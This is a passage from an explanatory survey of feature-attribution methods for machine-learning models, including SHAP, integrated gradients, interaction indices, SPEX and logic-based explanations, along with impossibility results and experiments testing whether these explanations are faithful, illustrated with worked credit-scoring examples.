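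Running a simulation can also be slow. If one run takes ten hours, a partial dependence plot with 20 points and 500 cases needs 10,000 runs, or more than 11 years of computing. Researchers therefore run the simulation on a limited number of inputs and train a fast model to imitate it. They call this model a surrogate too, but they usually choose it for speed and accuracy, and it may be a neural network that nobody can interpret. Palar and colleagues warn that such surrogates are as opaque as the simulation, and often more so. Researchers then apply post-hoc methods to the surrogate, so their explanation approximates a model that itself approximates the simulation.

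An explanation can describe a surrogate accurately and still be wrong about the simulation. Suppose a simulation computes the damage to a bridge as 2·x1·x2, where x1 is 1 in strong wind, x2 is 1 when there is ice on the bridge, and each is otherwise 0. If researchers run it with neither condition, with wind alone and with ice alone, all three runs return 0. A surrogate that fits these runs perfectly can return 0 for every input, and every plot and importance score computed from it will then show no effect from either condition.

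Researchers can often correct this more easily than a lender could, because they can run the simulation on combinations missing from their data. Palar and colleagues recommend using explanations to guide further exploration of the simulator. In the bridge example, one run with both wind and ice would reveal the damage.

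## Dividing a prediction among the input variables

Partial dependence plots and permutation scores describe a model over many cases, but an applicant who has been refused a loan wants to know the reason for that decision. Feature attribution gives each input variable a score for a single prediction. In the most popular methods, the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a reference output. If an applicant's predicted risk is two points above the reference, a lender could tell them that one point came from a short credit history and one from high credit use.

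In a model without interactions, each variable contributes a separate amount, so there is little room for disagreement about how to divide the prediction. When variables interact, part of the prediction depends on several variables together, and every method needs a rule for dividing that part among them.

### Shapley values and SHAP

The best-known rule comes from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint project among people whose contributions depend on who else takes part. To use it on a model, let v(S) be the output when only the inputs in the group S are present. With n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

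φi = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S and i) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every group S that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of inputs in the group. The second bracket is the change in output when i joins the group. The first is the share of all possible orders of arrival in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. The Shapley value is therefore the amount that i adds on average if the inputs arrive in random order.

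*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied Shapley values to single predictions under the name SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). Most models can't run with an input missing, so an analyst has to choose a baseline, the value or distribution of values that stands in for an absent input.

Suppose an applicant has both a short history and high credit use, and the baseline is an applicant with neither. In the product model, the first fact added contributes nothing and the second contributes two points. Each fact comes second in half of the orders, so each gets a score of 1. In the sum model, each fact contributes one point in either order, so each also gets a score of 1.

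| | Product model | Sum model |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of short history | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of high credit use | 1 | 1 |
| Output now | 2 | 2 |
| Output without the short history | 0 | 1 |

The applicant gets the same explanation for both models, although removing the short history lowers one model's output by two points and the other's by one. Any model produces these scores if it gives 0 points to applicants with neither fact, 2 points to those with both, and the same number of points, whether 0, 1 or 50, to everyone with just one of them.

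Lundberg and Lee justify the rule with three properties. Local accuracy means that the scores and the baseline output add up to the prediction. Missingness means that an input absent from the case gets a score of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that an input's contribution rises or stays the same whatever other inputs are present, that input's score must not fall. They show that Shapley values are the only additive scores with all three properties. This is a good argument for preferring Shapley values to other ways of dividing a prediction, but it doesn't show that the scores contain what the applicant wants to know.

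Computing the formula directly takes 2^n model outputs, so Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates the scores from a sample. Like LIME, it runs the model with various inputs switched off and fits a linear surrogate to the results. But it weights a sample with s inputs present by (n − 1) / [C · s · (n − s)], where C is the number of possible sets of s inputs. The weight is infinite when all or none of the inputs are present, which forces the surrogate to be exact in those two cases. For the applicant above, the surrogate fitted to the product model is x1 + x2, which is the same as the sum model.

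### Integrated gradients

Analysts of neural networks often use integrated gradients, a method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). It follows a straight line from the baseline x′ to the case x, and averages the rate at which the output changes with each input along the way. The score of input i is

(xi − x′i) · ∫ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα, with α running from 0 to 1.

With a baseline of (0,0), both inputs equal α along the straight line to (1,1), where α rises from 0 to 1. The product model's output changes with x1 at a rate of 2·x2, or 2α, which averages 1 along the line, so x1 gets a score of 1. By symmetry, x2 does too. The sum model's rate is 1 everywhere, so both inputs again score 1. Integrated gradients therefore doesn't distinguish the two models for this applicant either.

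Integrated gradients is practical for large networks because a few gradient calculations give a good approximation. But its scores depend on the model's behaviour between the baseline and the case, even where no real case could lie. For yes/no facts, 2·x1²·x2 gives the same four outputs as the product model, since squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing. Its Shapley values are therefore the same, but integrated gradients gives 4/3 to the short history and 2/3 to credit use. The difference comes entirely from fractional inputs, such as half a short history, which no real applicant has.

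Other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims that only integrated gradients has certain properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four corrected sets of conditions, each satisfied only by integrated gradients within a class of attribution methods. These results do not help explain interactions between input variables, which the 2017 paper acknowledges it does not address.

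### The baseline is part of the answer

Changing the baseline changes the scores, even though the model and the applicant stay the same. These are the Shapley values of the short history and of high credit use for the applicant with both:

| Baseline | Product model | Sum model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| High credit use only | 2 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| All four possible applicants, equally likely | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

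All of these scores are correct, but they explain different gaps. The first row explains the gap between the applicant's two points and the score of someone with neither fact. The last row explains the gap between the applicant's two points and the average, which is 0.5 in the product model and 1 in the sum model. Integrated gradients, averaged over the same four baselines, gives the same results as the last row.

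The average baseline gives the two models different scores, 0.75 and 0.5, but it doesn't distinguish the product model from every additive model. The additive model 1.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 1 also gives this applicant two points, has an average of 0.5, and produces scores of 0.75 and 0.75. Removing the short history lowers this model's output by 1.5, compared with 2 for the product model, but an applicant who received only the prediction, the average and the two scores couldn't tell the two models apart.

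When inputs are correlated, the analyst must also choose how to remove an input. *INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) distinguishes three ways. The analyst can replace the input with a fixed value, with values drawn from all cases (the marginal version), or with values drawn only from cases that match the inputs still present (the conditional version). Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the conditional version but often approximate it by treating the inputs as independent. According to *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025), analysts mainly use the marginal version because it is much easier to estimate.

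Like partial dependence, the marginal version has the drawback of running the model on combinations that may never occur. The conditional version avoids them, but can give a nonzero value to an input that the model ignores. Suppose a score is x1, so it counts only a short history, and that 40% of applicants have both facts, 40% have neither, and 10% have each alone. For an applicant with both, the conditional Shapley values are 0.35 for the short history and 0.15 for credit use. Credit use gets a nonzero value because it helps predict whether the history is short. The marginal version gives 0.5 and 0, which is the better answer for an auditor who wants to know which inputs the lender's formula uses.

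Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions, and they want researchers to report their baseline and other choices along with the scores. Applicants would need the same information, because "one point for your short history" has no definite meaning unless they know what the lender compared them with.

### Scores for pairs and larger groups

One remedy is to score the interaction separately. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) describes the pairwise interaction as the output with both inputs, minus the output with each alone, plus the output with neither. If the model has other inputs, an interaction index averages this quantity over the groups of them that could be present. With the (0,0) baseline, the interaction is 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2 in the product model and 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 in the sum model.

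Bordt and von Luxburg build a series of explanations in this way, called n-Shapley values, which score every group of up to n inputs. At n = 1, they are ordinary Shapley values. At n = 2, an analyst subtracts half of each pair's interaction from the score of each input in the pair and reports the interaction separately. Each fact then scores 0 and the pair scores 2 in the product model, while each fact scores 1 and the pair scores 0 in the sum model. Either applicant could now use these scores to work out what each correction would do.

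These results follow from splitting a model into terms for single inputs, pairs and larger groups. The baseline determines the split. Bordt and von Luxburg show that an input's ordinary Shapley value is its own term, plus half of every pair term that includes it, a third of every such triple term, and so on. For the applicant with both facts, the average baseline gives the product model a term of 0.5 for each fact and 0.5 for the pair, so each fact scores 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75.

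Opposite terms can cancel in this sum, so a variable can get zero even when it affects the prediction. Suppose a score is x1 + 3·x2 − 2·x1·x2, so that changing x1 from 0 to 1 adds a point when x2 is 0 and removes one when x2 is 1. At (1,1), with the (0,0) baseline, x1 gets 1 − 1 = 0, even though setting x1 to 0 would raise the score from 2 to 3.

If a model has no interactions among more than n inputs, n-Shapley values recover all of its terms exactly. The marginal version does this however strongly the inputs are correlated, but the conditional version requires them to be independent. The same guarantee applies to two other families of interaction scores, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap. Ordinary SHAP scores are therefore exact for an additive model, even if its curves are very irregular. Bordt and von Luxburg checked this on an additive model of commuting times, where Kernel SHAP scores for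 one input lay almost exactly on the model's curve for that input.

If the model contains interactions among more than n variables, those interactions affect the scores for smaller groups. Different models can then have the same n-Shapley values, just as the product and sum models have the same ordinary Shapley values.

Even a correct interaction score can be hard to interpret. *How do features act in an individual prediction* (2026) points out that existing indices don't show whether a negative interaction means that two inputs substitute for each other or that one switches the other off. For example, one lender might give two points to applicants with a short history, high credit use or both. Another might give two points for a short history, but only if the applicant doesn't have high credit use. The interaction is −2 in both cases. With only two inputs, a reader can distinguish the cases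 by the inputs' separate terms, which are 2 and 2 for the first lender and 2 and 0 for the second. Distinguishing them is much harder when each input belongs to many interactions.

Computing these scores also takes a lot of time and memory. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *TT-FSI* that existing programs for Faith-Shap need memory that grows as 4^n, which is about a trillion entries for 20 inputs. Their method was up to 280 times faster than the baseline program and handled 20 inputs, where all competing methods failed. But it must still process about a million groups of inputs at that size, and each additional input doubles that number.

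### Interactions among a thousand inputs

Twenty inputs is far too few for a language model, which may take hundreds of words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that classifies the review "Her acting never fails to impress" as positive. Methods that score words separately give positive scores to both "never" and "fails". The paper's method instead finds the double negative, an interaction between the two words.

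A 1,000-word input contains more than eight trillion groups of five words, too many to test one by one. SPEX assumes that only a few interactions matter and that each involves few words. It hides selected words, records the model's output, and treats that output as a sum of terms, one for each group of words. The sign of each term depends on whether SPEX has hidden an even or an odd number of the words in that group.

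Kang and colleagues choose the masks so that the terms fall into a limited number of bins, and they can measure only each bin's total. If large terms are rare, many bins contain just one large term. To identify it, they run the model on further masks with particular words switched, which changes the sign of the bin's total in a pattern specific to one group of words. Decoding that pattern works like correcting errors in a digital message. By their formula, an input of 1,000 words would require roughly 38,000 runs of the model.

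Tests of SPEX used film reviews and two sets of questions about long passages. Each test hid random words or sentences in a text and measured how well an explanation predicted the model's output. On long inputs, SPEX was up to 20% more faithful by this measure than methods that score inputs separately. On short inputs, high-order interaction indices did about as well but took much longer. In one question with 128 sentences of background, the strongest three-way interaction was between exactly the three sentences people had marked as containing the answer. This match makes the explanation plausible, but the model could in principle have used other sentences.

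A random mask hides about half of the words, so these tests mostly measure how the explanation performs on badly damaged texts. An explanation could do well there and still miss the effect of changing one word in the original.

Kang and colleagues also changed the trolley problem, a standard ethics puzzle, so that the trolley was heading away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini, a language model, gave the wrong answer about pulling the lever 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most harmful scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful four-way interaction of "pulling" and "lever" with both occurrences of "trolley", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. This clue is more useful than SHAP's scores, and a developer could test it by rewording the question.

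SPEX can fail if many interactions matter, and Kang and colleagues admit that it may need too many runs for slow or expensive models. To reduce the number of runs, *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) first fits a fast regression model to sampled outputs. It uses 2,048 runs to explain how a model matches an image with a caption, which depends on interactions between parts of the image and parts of the text. How much this reduces the number of runs needed depends on how well the fast model captures the interactions in the original.

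### A proof that scores may not reveal behaviour

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if an input changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of clinical trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment. The paper proves that such conclusions are sometimes no better than guesses.

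Their theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies two conditions:

- Completeness requires the scores to add up to the prediction minus the average output over the baseline.
- Linearity requires that, if a model just adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both. The theorem also assumes that the model comes from a rich class. For any model in the class, there must be others that behave the same way near the case but take various simple shapes elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this requirement, but linear models don't. The inputs must also be continuous, and some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood of interest.

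Someone might use only the scores to decide between two kinds of local behaviour, such as whether the output rises or falls with income. Such a test has two success rates, the chance of recognizing a rise and the chance of recognizing a fall, each measured on the model where the test does worst. By the theorem, these rates add up to at most 100%. Tossing a coin achieves 50% and 50%, and always answering "rises" achieves 100% and 0%, so no test based on the scores has a better guarantee than guessing.

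For example, suppose two networks use only income, and both give an applicant 5 points. The baseline is a person who earns $40,000 less, to whom both give 3 points. By completeness, income gets a score of 5 − 3 = 2 in both networks. The score depends only on these two outputs, so it would be the same even if earning $1,000 more raised the applicant's points in one network and lowered them in the other. Someone could even produce any score by changing the output for the baseline, without altering the model near the applicant. The example contains no interaction, so removing interactions wouldn't by itself make the score for a single case a reliable guide to the effect of small changes.

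### Whether the theorem matters in practice

The theorem is about guarantees for every model in a class, but the models people actually train may be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues address this possibility with an average-case result for a very small class, a·x^n − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. Suppose n = 2 and the baseline is symmetric around zero with an average square of 0.75. At x = 1, the output rises with x if a is above 0.5, but the attribution is a/4 − 1, which is positive only if a is above 4. The attribution therefore has the wrong sign for about 31% of these models.

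Their general result is that the sign is wrong between a quarter and half of the time. The published statement doesn't require the baseline to average zero, but the result fails without a condition like that. For instance, if the baseline is the single point 0.85, the sign is wrong for only about 1.4% of the models with n = 2. The average-case result therefore shows that errors can be common even among simple models, but it doesn't show that they usually are common.

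Their experiments provide more direct evidence. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data on subjects such as credit approval and wine, and three of images. For 20 examples per network, they changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range. They then checked whether the scores showed which way the output moved and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test.

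Plain gradients, smoothed gradients, and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on the images. The image results are less persuasive for SHAP because the researchers changed single pixels but approximated SHAP's scores by covering groups of pixels. The tabular results don't have this problem.

A defender of SHAP could say that these tests used it for the wrong purpose. Bordt and von Luxburg make a similar point: Shapley values don't depend on the model's behaviour near the case being explained. The scores explain how the prediction differs from a baseline, and they may do that perfectly without showing how a small change in an input would affect it. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't justify treating a positive score as a reason to lower that input.

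Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and running the model to answer it. For an applicant with both facts, running the model again without the short history gives the answer that the Shapley values obscured. For continuous inputs, an analyst can try many nearby values. If the output can't change faster than some known rate, any large change must extend over a range of values, so random trials will eventually find it.

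In one example, an analyst wants to know whether changing ten pixels by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. With about 20,000 runs of the model, the analyst has a more than 90% chance of detecting such an effect and no risk of a false alarm. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of inputs that change together. The analyst also needs access to the model, which a refused applicant rarely has.

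### What a reader must already know about the model

Enouen and Liu prove that SHAP scores are enough to settle every question about a family of models only if the models have no interactions between inputs. Otherwise, the scores mix the interactions into the single-input terms. They also prove that Faith-Shap scores of order k are enough only if no interaction involves more than k inputs.

This is compatible with the income example, in which SHAP failed without any interaction, because the two results concern different amounts of information. A score for one applicant gives one point on the income curve, but scores for applicants at every income trace out the whole curve. Someone with enough scores can therefore reconstruct the model if it has no interactions. When it does have them, the scores of applicants with the same income differ, and the reader can't recover the separate terms from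 them.

Enouen and Liu use the conditional version of SHAP, so they also count interactions that arise from correlations between the inputs. When most applicants have either both facts or neither, even the sum model has such an interaction. A lender with correlated data therefore can't satisfy their condition just by using an additive formula. Bordt and von Luxburg's guarantee still applies to that formula if the lender uses the marginal version.

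To check SHAP in practice, Enouen and Liu suggest training an additive model on the same data. They consider SHAP generally trustworthy if the additive model easily matches the complex model's accuracy or reproduces its predictions. They expect such a match on many tabular datasets but find a large gap between the models in recognizing birds in photographs. Comparing predictions is safer than comparing accuracy, because a complex model can contain interactions that don't improve its accuracy. An additive model could then be just as accurate but give individual applicants different predictions from the complex model's.

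The reader begins with a set of models that the lender might be using. Knowing the prediction rules out some of them, and an explanation may rule out more. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative only if the remaining set is less flexible than the set left by the prediction alone. They measure flexibility by how well the models in a set can fit random labels. Repeating the prediction as its own explanation would be perfectly faithful but uninformative, because it rules out no more models.

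They prove that SHAP scores are informative if the reader knows that the model is a shallow decision tree, but not if it could be any decision tree. In the credit example, a reader who knows that the model is additive can reconstruct the sum model from the prediction, the (0,0) baseline and scores of 1 and 1. Without that knowledge, the reader can't rule out the product model.

Günther and colleagues therefore propose that developers either disclose a limit on the model's complexity or certify that an explanation holds throughout a region around the case. They doubt that current local explanations alone could satisfy Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. Their criterion may be too strict for some uses, since an explanation can rule out the one model an applicant is worried about without making the whole set of models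 less flexible. But the applicant would need a way to know that the explanation had ruled that model out.

### Advice that changes abruptly

Researchers often want attributions to be robust, so that a small change in the case does not change the scores much. They also want the scores to provide recourse, which is advice on how to get a different decision. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2023) proves that no single method can always achieve both.

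Suppose a bank approves loans of up to $10,000 under one scheme and loans of at least $20,000 under another, and refuses everything in between. Someone who requests $14,900 should ask for less, and someone who requests $15,100 should ask for more. A useful score for the loan amount must therefore have opposite signs for these two nearly identical applicants. A robust method's score would have to change smoothly from one sign to the other, so it would be zero at some amount in between, and an applicant who requested that amount would get no advice.

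Fokkema and colleagues give counterexamples for LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and a smoothed gradient method. The problem also affects counterfactual explanations, which show the applicant a similar case with a different outcome. One solution is to allow several answers, so the bank could tell an applicant in the middle that either a smaller or a larger request would succeed. For some classes of continuous functions, a single attribution can still provide recourse.

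This result is narrower than Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, because the conflict arises where the best advice changes direction. It is also less troubling, because explanations should not always be stable. An abrupt change in the explanation is correct when there are two different ways to change the model's prediction.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns the stability of input rankings across models rather than across applicants. When two inputs are strongly correlated, equally good models may differ in which one they rely on more. No single ranking of all the inputs can then be faithful to every model.

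### Exact explanations from logic

Logic-based explanations identify sets of input values instead of dividing the prediction among the variables. An abductive explanation is a set of input values that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are. A contrastive explanation is a set of input values that could reverse the decision if they changed. Neither kind of set includes unnecessary values.

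In the earlier example, two lenders refuse anyone with at least one point, and the applicant has both facts. Under the product model, it takes both facts to guarantee the refusal, and changing either one could reverse it. Under the sum model, either fact alone guarantees the refusal, and only changing both could reverse it. The two models therefore get opposite explanations, whereas SHAP and integrated gradients gave both models scores of 1 and 1. Every set of facts that guarantees the decision shares at least one fact with every set whose change could reverse it, so software can derive the complete list of one kind of set from the complete list of the other.

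Logical analysis and SHAP can give opposite answers about which input matters. Suppose a lender gives 1 risk point to anyone with a guarantor. Applicants without one get 0 points if they own a home and 4 if they don't. For a homeowner with a guarantor, the guarantor alone guarantees the score of 1, and owning a home makes no difference. But if all four kinds of applicant are equally likely, SHAP gives the guarantor 0 and home ownership −0.5. These SHAP values correctly explain the difference between the applicant's score and the average of 1.5, which includes people without guarantors. They would mislead an applicant who wanted to know what determined their own score.

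To compute a logic-based explanation, software needs a precise description of the model, which it then searches for a proof. The search is quick for a single decision tree but hard in general for neural networks, so the method can become impractical for the models that people most want explained.

The guarantee can also make an explanation too long to use. It covers every combination of the remaining inputs, including impossible ones, so the explanation can need an extra fact just to rule out a case that could never occur. If a model has 30 inputs and its decision depends on interactions among most of them, the shortest exact explanation might list 25 facts. Even an applicant who trusted that list might not know which item to work on first.

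## Testing whether an explanation is faithful to the model

A logic-based explanation comes with a proof that it fits the model, but LIME, SHAP and saliency maps do not, so researchers test by experiment whether these methods predict what the model will do when an input changes.

### Agreement and validity

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define faithfulness in a way that people can check. They work at Guide Labs, the company that built Steerling-8B, the language model with a readable concept layer. Their definition refers to interventions, which are deliberate changes to a model's input or internal state, such as hiding a word. For a chosen set of interventions, a faithful explanation must meet two conditions:

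- Agreement requires the explanation to predict how much each intervention changes the output, within a stated tolerance.
- Validity requires the model's training to have covered inputs or states like the ones the interventions produce.

Suppose an applicant has both a short history and high credit use, and the product model gives them two points. SHAP scores each fact 1 when the baseline is an applicant with neither. Removing one fact at a time and recording the change gives each fact a score of 2. The table compares both sets of scores with what the model does.

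| Fact corrected | Actual fall | Predicted by scores of 1 and 1 | Predicted by scores of 2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short history only | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| High credit use only | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 4 |

SHAP's scores correctly predict the effect of correcting both facts, but not of correcting either one alone. The other scores do the opposite. No pair of scores gets all three rows right, because each score would have to be 2 and so would their sum. The best compromise gives each fact 4/3 and is off by 2/3 of a point in every row. For the sum model, scores of 1 and 1 predict the effect of every correction exactly. An interaction therefore limits how faithful any list of separate scores can be, unless the analyst restricts the interventions.

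Validity can fail even when the predictions are right. If every applicant in the training records had both facts or neither, the model's output for someone with only one depends on how the learning algorithm happened to extrapolate. Madsen and colleagues think SHAP often has this problem, because analysts replace missing words with zeros or random words that the model was not trained on. They think gradients have trouble with agreement instead. A gradient measures the response to a tiny change in an input, whereas people usually want to know what would happen if the input were absent.

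The validity condition suits Steerling-8B, which learned from texts with hidden words, and Guide Labs has an interest in promoting it. The condition is too strict for some purposes. A lender's model may score an applicant unlike anyone in its training data. That score still decides the application, and an explanation that predicts the score is right about the model. Validity matters more when an analyst uses an artificial input to stand for missing information.

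### Why there is usually no answer key

Anyone with access to a model can check the predicted effect of one change to the input by making the change and running the model. But a thirty-word message has more than a billion combinations of words to remove, so a check can cover only a sample of them. Many explanations also don't specify which change's effect their scores are supposed to predict. In the product model, the importance of a short history could reasonably be 2 (for an applicant with high credit use), 0 (for one without it) or 1 (the Shapley value).

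Sara Hooker and colleagues point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that if people knew which inputs mattered to a model, they would not need a method to estimate it. Researchers have therefore looked for situations in which they know something about the right answer in advance.

### Randomising the model

If a saliency map shows what a network learned, it should change when the learned weights are replaced with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on trained image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised the weights progressively, from the layer nearest the output down, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They also randomised single layers while keeping the others unchanged.

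In a companion test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network on them until it had memorised more than 95%. Its accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

Plain gradient maps changed substantially in both tests, as did those from GradCAM, which highlights regions using one of the network's last layers. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, and its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained model. Such maps can't help an engineer find what is wrong with a network.

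The result for integrated gradients depends on how one compares the maps. In a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. But the signs of the scores were scrambled, and the correlation between the old and new signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. The outline survives because the formula multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so with a black baseline every black pixel scores zero under any model. A viewer could therefore easily mistake a map of an untrained network for a sensible explanation.

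Adebayo and colleagues describe their tests as a search for invariances, changes to the model or data that leave the explanation the same. An analyst can reject a method if one of its invariances conflicts with the task. SHAP gives the product and sum models identical scores. That is acceptable if the lender only wants to divide up the two points, but it makes SHAP unsuitable for advice about correcting one fact.

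Passing the test is weak evidence of faithfulness. A method that coloured pixels with random numbers computed from the weights would explain nothing, but it would still pass because its output would change completely whenever the weights did.

Failing the test is also less conclusive than it first appeared. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the data and the task. If an image contains one object, maps from trained and untrained networks may both highlight it. The study therefore put several objects in each image and trained networks to label the image by only one of them, such as a digit or a shape. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps clearly differed from those of a random network. Both it and the plain gradient passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer one over the other.

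Researchers still use the 2018 test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier, found little similarity between the maps before and after randomising the weights, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. The test doesn't establish this, because it shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

Random controls have also helped check the measures researchers use to judge explanations. Madsen and colleagues cite a 2026 study of sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into many separate features. Randomised versions did as well as fully trained ones on two kinds of measure, so a good result on those measures doesn't show that the features reflect what the network learned.

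### Removing the inputs that rank highest

A more direct test is to delete the pixels that an explanation ranks highest and see how far the model's accuracy falls. But a picture full of blank pixels looks like nothing in the training data. To measure how much this matters, Hooker and colleagues took images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour.

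| Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Originals | 76.68% |
| 90% of pixels replaced, original network | 0.5% |
| 90% of pixels replaced, network retrained on such images | 63.53% |

A retrained network could still classify most images correctly from the remaining tenth of the pixels. The original network's accuracy therefore fell almost entirely because the altered images were unlike the ones it was trained on, rather than because they had lost information.

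In Hooker and colleagues' test, called remove and retrain, the analyst uses the method under test to rank the pixels of every training and test image by importance. The analyst replaces the top 10% with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images, and repeats this for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall quickly as more pixels are replaced. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each condition, on three collections of photographs, and compared 18 ways of ranking pixels with a random ranking and an edge detector.

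They first tried the procedure on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative. They used a deliberately bad ranking that put the 12 useless inputs first. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell as those inputs were removed, which made the ranking look good. When the model was retrained, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the inputs had been removed, as it should.

On the photographs, plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than the random ranking. Averaging the squared scores of many noisy copies of an image, or taking the variance of the scores, did far better. Averaging the scores without squaring them did worse than using a single copy.

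The test has the same weakness as permutation importance with retraining. It measures what a new network can learn from the remaining inputs, which may differ from what the original network used. Hooker and colleagues still think that pixels whose removal lowers accuracy very likely mattered to the original network.

Duplicated information also makes this test unreliable. Suppose a lender's records contain the same fact in two columns and the model uses only one. A faithful ranking puts that column first, but removing it doesn't reduce accuracy because the retrained model can use the copy. Hooker and colleagues reply that accuracy will drop sharply once the last copy is removed, and that testing at several levels of removal will reveal this. But a faithful ranking puts the unused copy near the bottom, so the drop would come only after most other columns had been removed, too late to count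 as evidence for the ranking.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that the test is also persistently biased in favour of blurry maps. This is probably because neighbouring pixels contain much the same information, so deleting a patch destroys more of it than deleting the same number of scattered pixels. A method could therefore do better on the test by spreading its scores over a region, regardless of what the network uses. Even so, the test has been popular for ranking methods and as a starting point for new measures.

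Retraining a network for every explanation method also takes a lot of compute. Madsen and colleagues avoid this by hiding words when they first train the model, so that it learns to handle missing information. An analyst can then remove a word without giving the model a kind of input it has never seen. However, scoring each word separately can still give wrong results when words interact.

### Planting a false cue

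Researchers can check explanations against a known answer by controlling what a model learns. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added misleading signals to training images and trained models that verifiably relied on them. For example, if all the pictures of one class have a blurred background, a model can learn to recognise the blur instead of the object. They then tested whether explanations would reveal this reliance to someone who didn't know what the signal was.

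They tested feature attribution and two other types of explanation. Concept activation measures how strongly a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes, affects the output. Training-point ranking lists the training examples most relevant to a prediction. None of the three was effective when the user did not know the planted signal beforehand, and they did especially badly with signals that are hard to see, such as the blur. Feature attribution also sometimes indicated that a model relied on a planted signal when the model didn't.

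LIME did expose a newsgroup classifier that relied on the word "Posting", but anybody can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism. Blur is harder to spot because it is a property of a whole region. When a heatmap highlights the background, the viewer can't tell whether the model is responding to its colour, its contents or its sharpness. Concept activation could test for blur directly, but only if the user thought of blur first.

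*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concluded more hopefully that some post-hoc explanations may detect unknown signals. It compared explanations of models that rely on a planted signal with explanations of models that don't. A difference between them shows that the explanations contain relevant information, but a person might not notice it, especially an engineer who has only one model and no clean version for comparison.

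None of these experiments used models designed to deceive, but *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) reviews evidence that developers can build discriminatory models whose SHAP and LIME explanations look fair.

### Training a model on nothing

A more recent test removes every real signal instead of planting a false one. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained two language models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, to classify meaningless sequences of 20 items, such as random commas and full stops. The labels were also random, so there was nothing to learn, and the trained models performed at about chance. The researchers recorded which item each of six attribution methods ranked highest. Across a thousand test sequences and ten training runs, a method with no positional bias should rank each of the 20 positions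 highest about equally often.

None of the methods did. On the commas and full stops, the plain gradient had by far the strongest position bias, scoring 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1. For ModernBERT, it strongly favoured the beginning of the sequence. LIME scored 0.23 for BERT and 0.07 for ModernBERT. Overall, the newer model, ModernBERT, had less position bias than BERT but more bias towards particular words or punctuation marks.

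Some of this bias may come from the networks. A network that has learned nothing useful may still respond more to the first item than to the tenth, and a method that pointed to the first item would then be faithful. But the six methods gave different patterns for the same trained networks, so the networks can't account for all of the bias.

Kamp and colleagues also tried two standard measures of faithfulness: how much the model's output changes when only the top-ranked words are kept, and how much it changes when those words are removed. Both were close to zero for every method and didn't show that the plain gradient was unusual. Deleting words hardly changes the output of a model that ignores its input, so these measures can't distinguish good explanations of such a model from bad ones.

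The biases were mostly smaller when the models had something to learn. In a second experiment, the models detected statements about causes almost perfectly. Each positive example joined three such statements, and the data included all six possible orders. The explanations of BERT slightly favored whichever statement came last, although position should not affect which words rank highest if one statement dominates.

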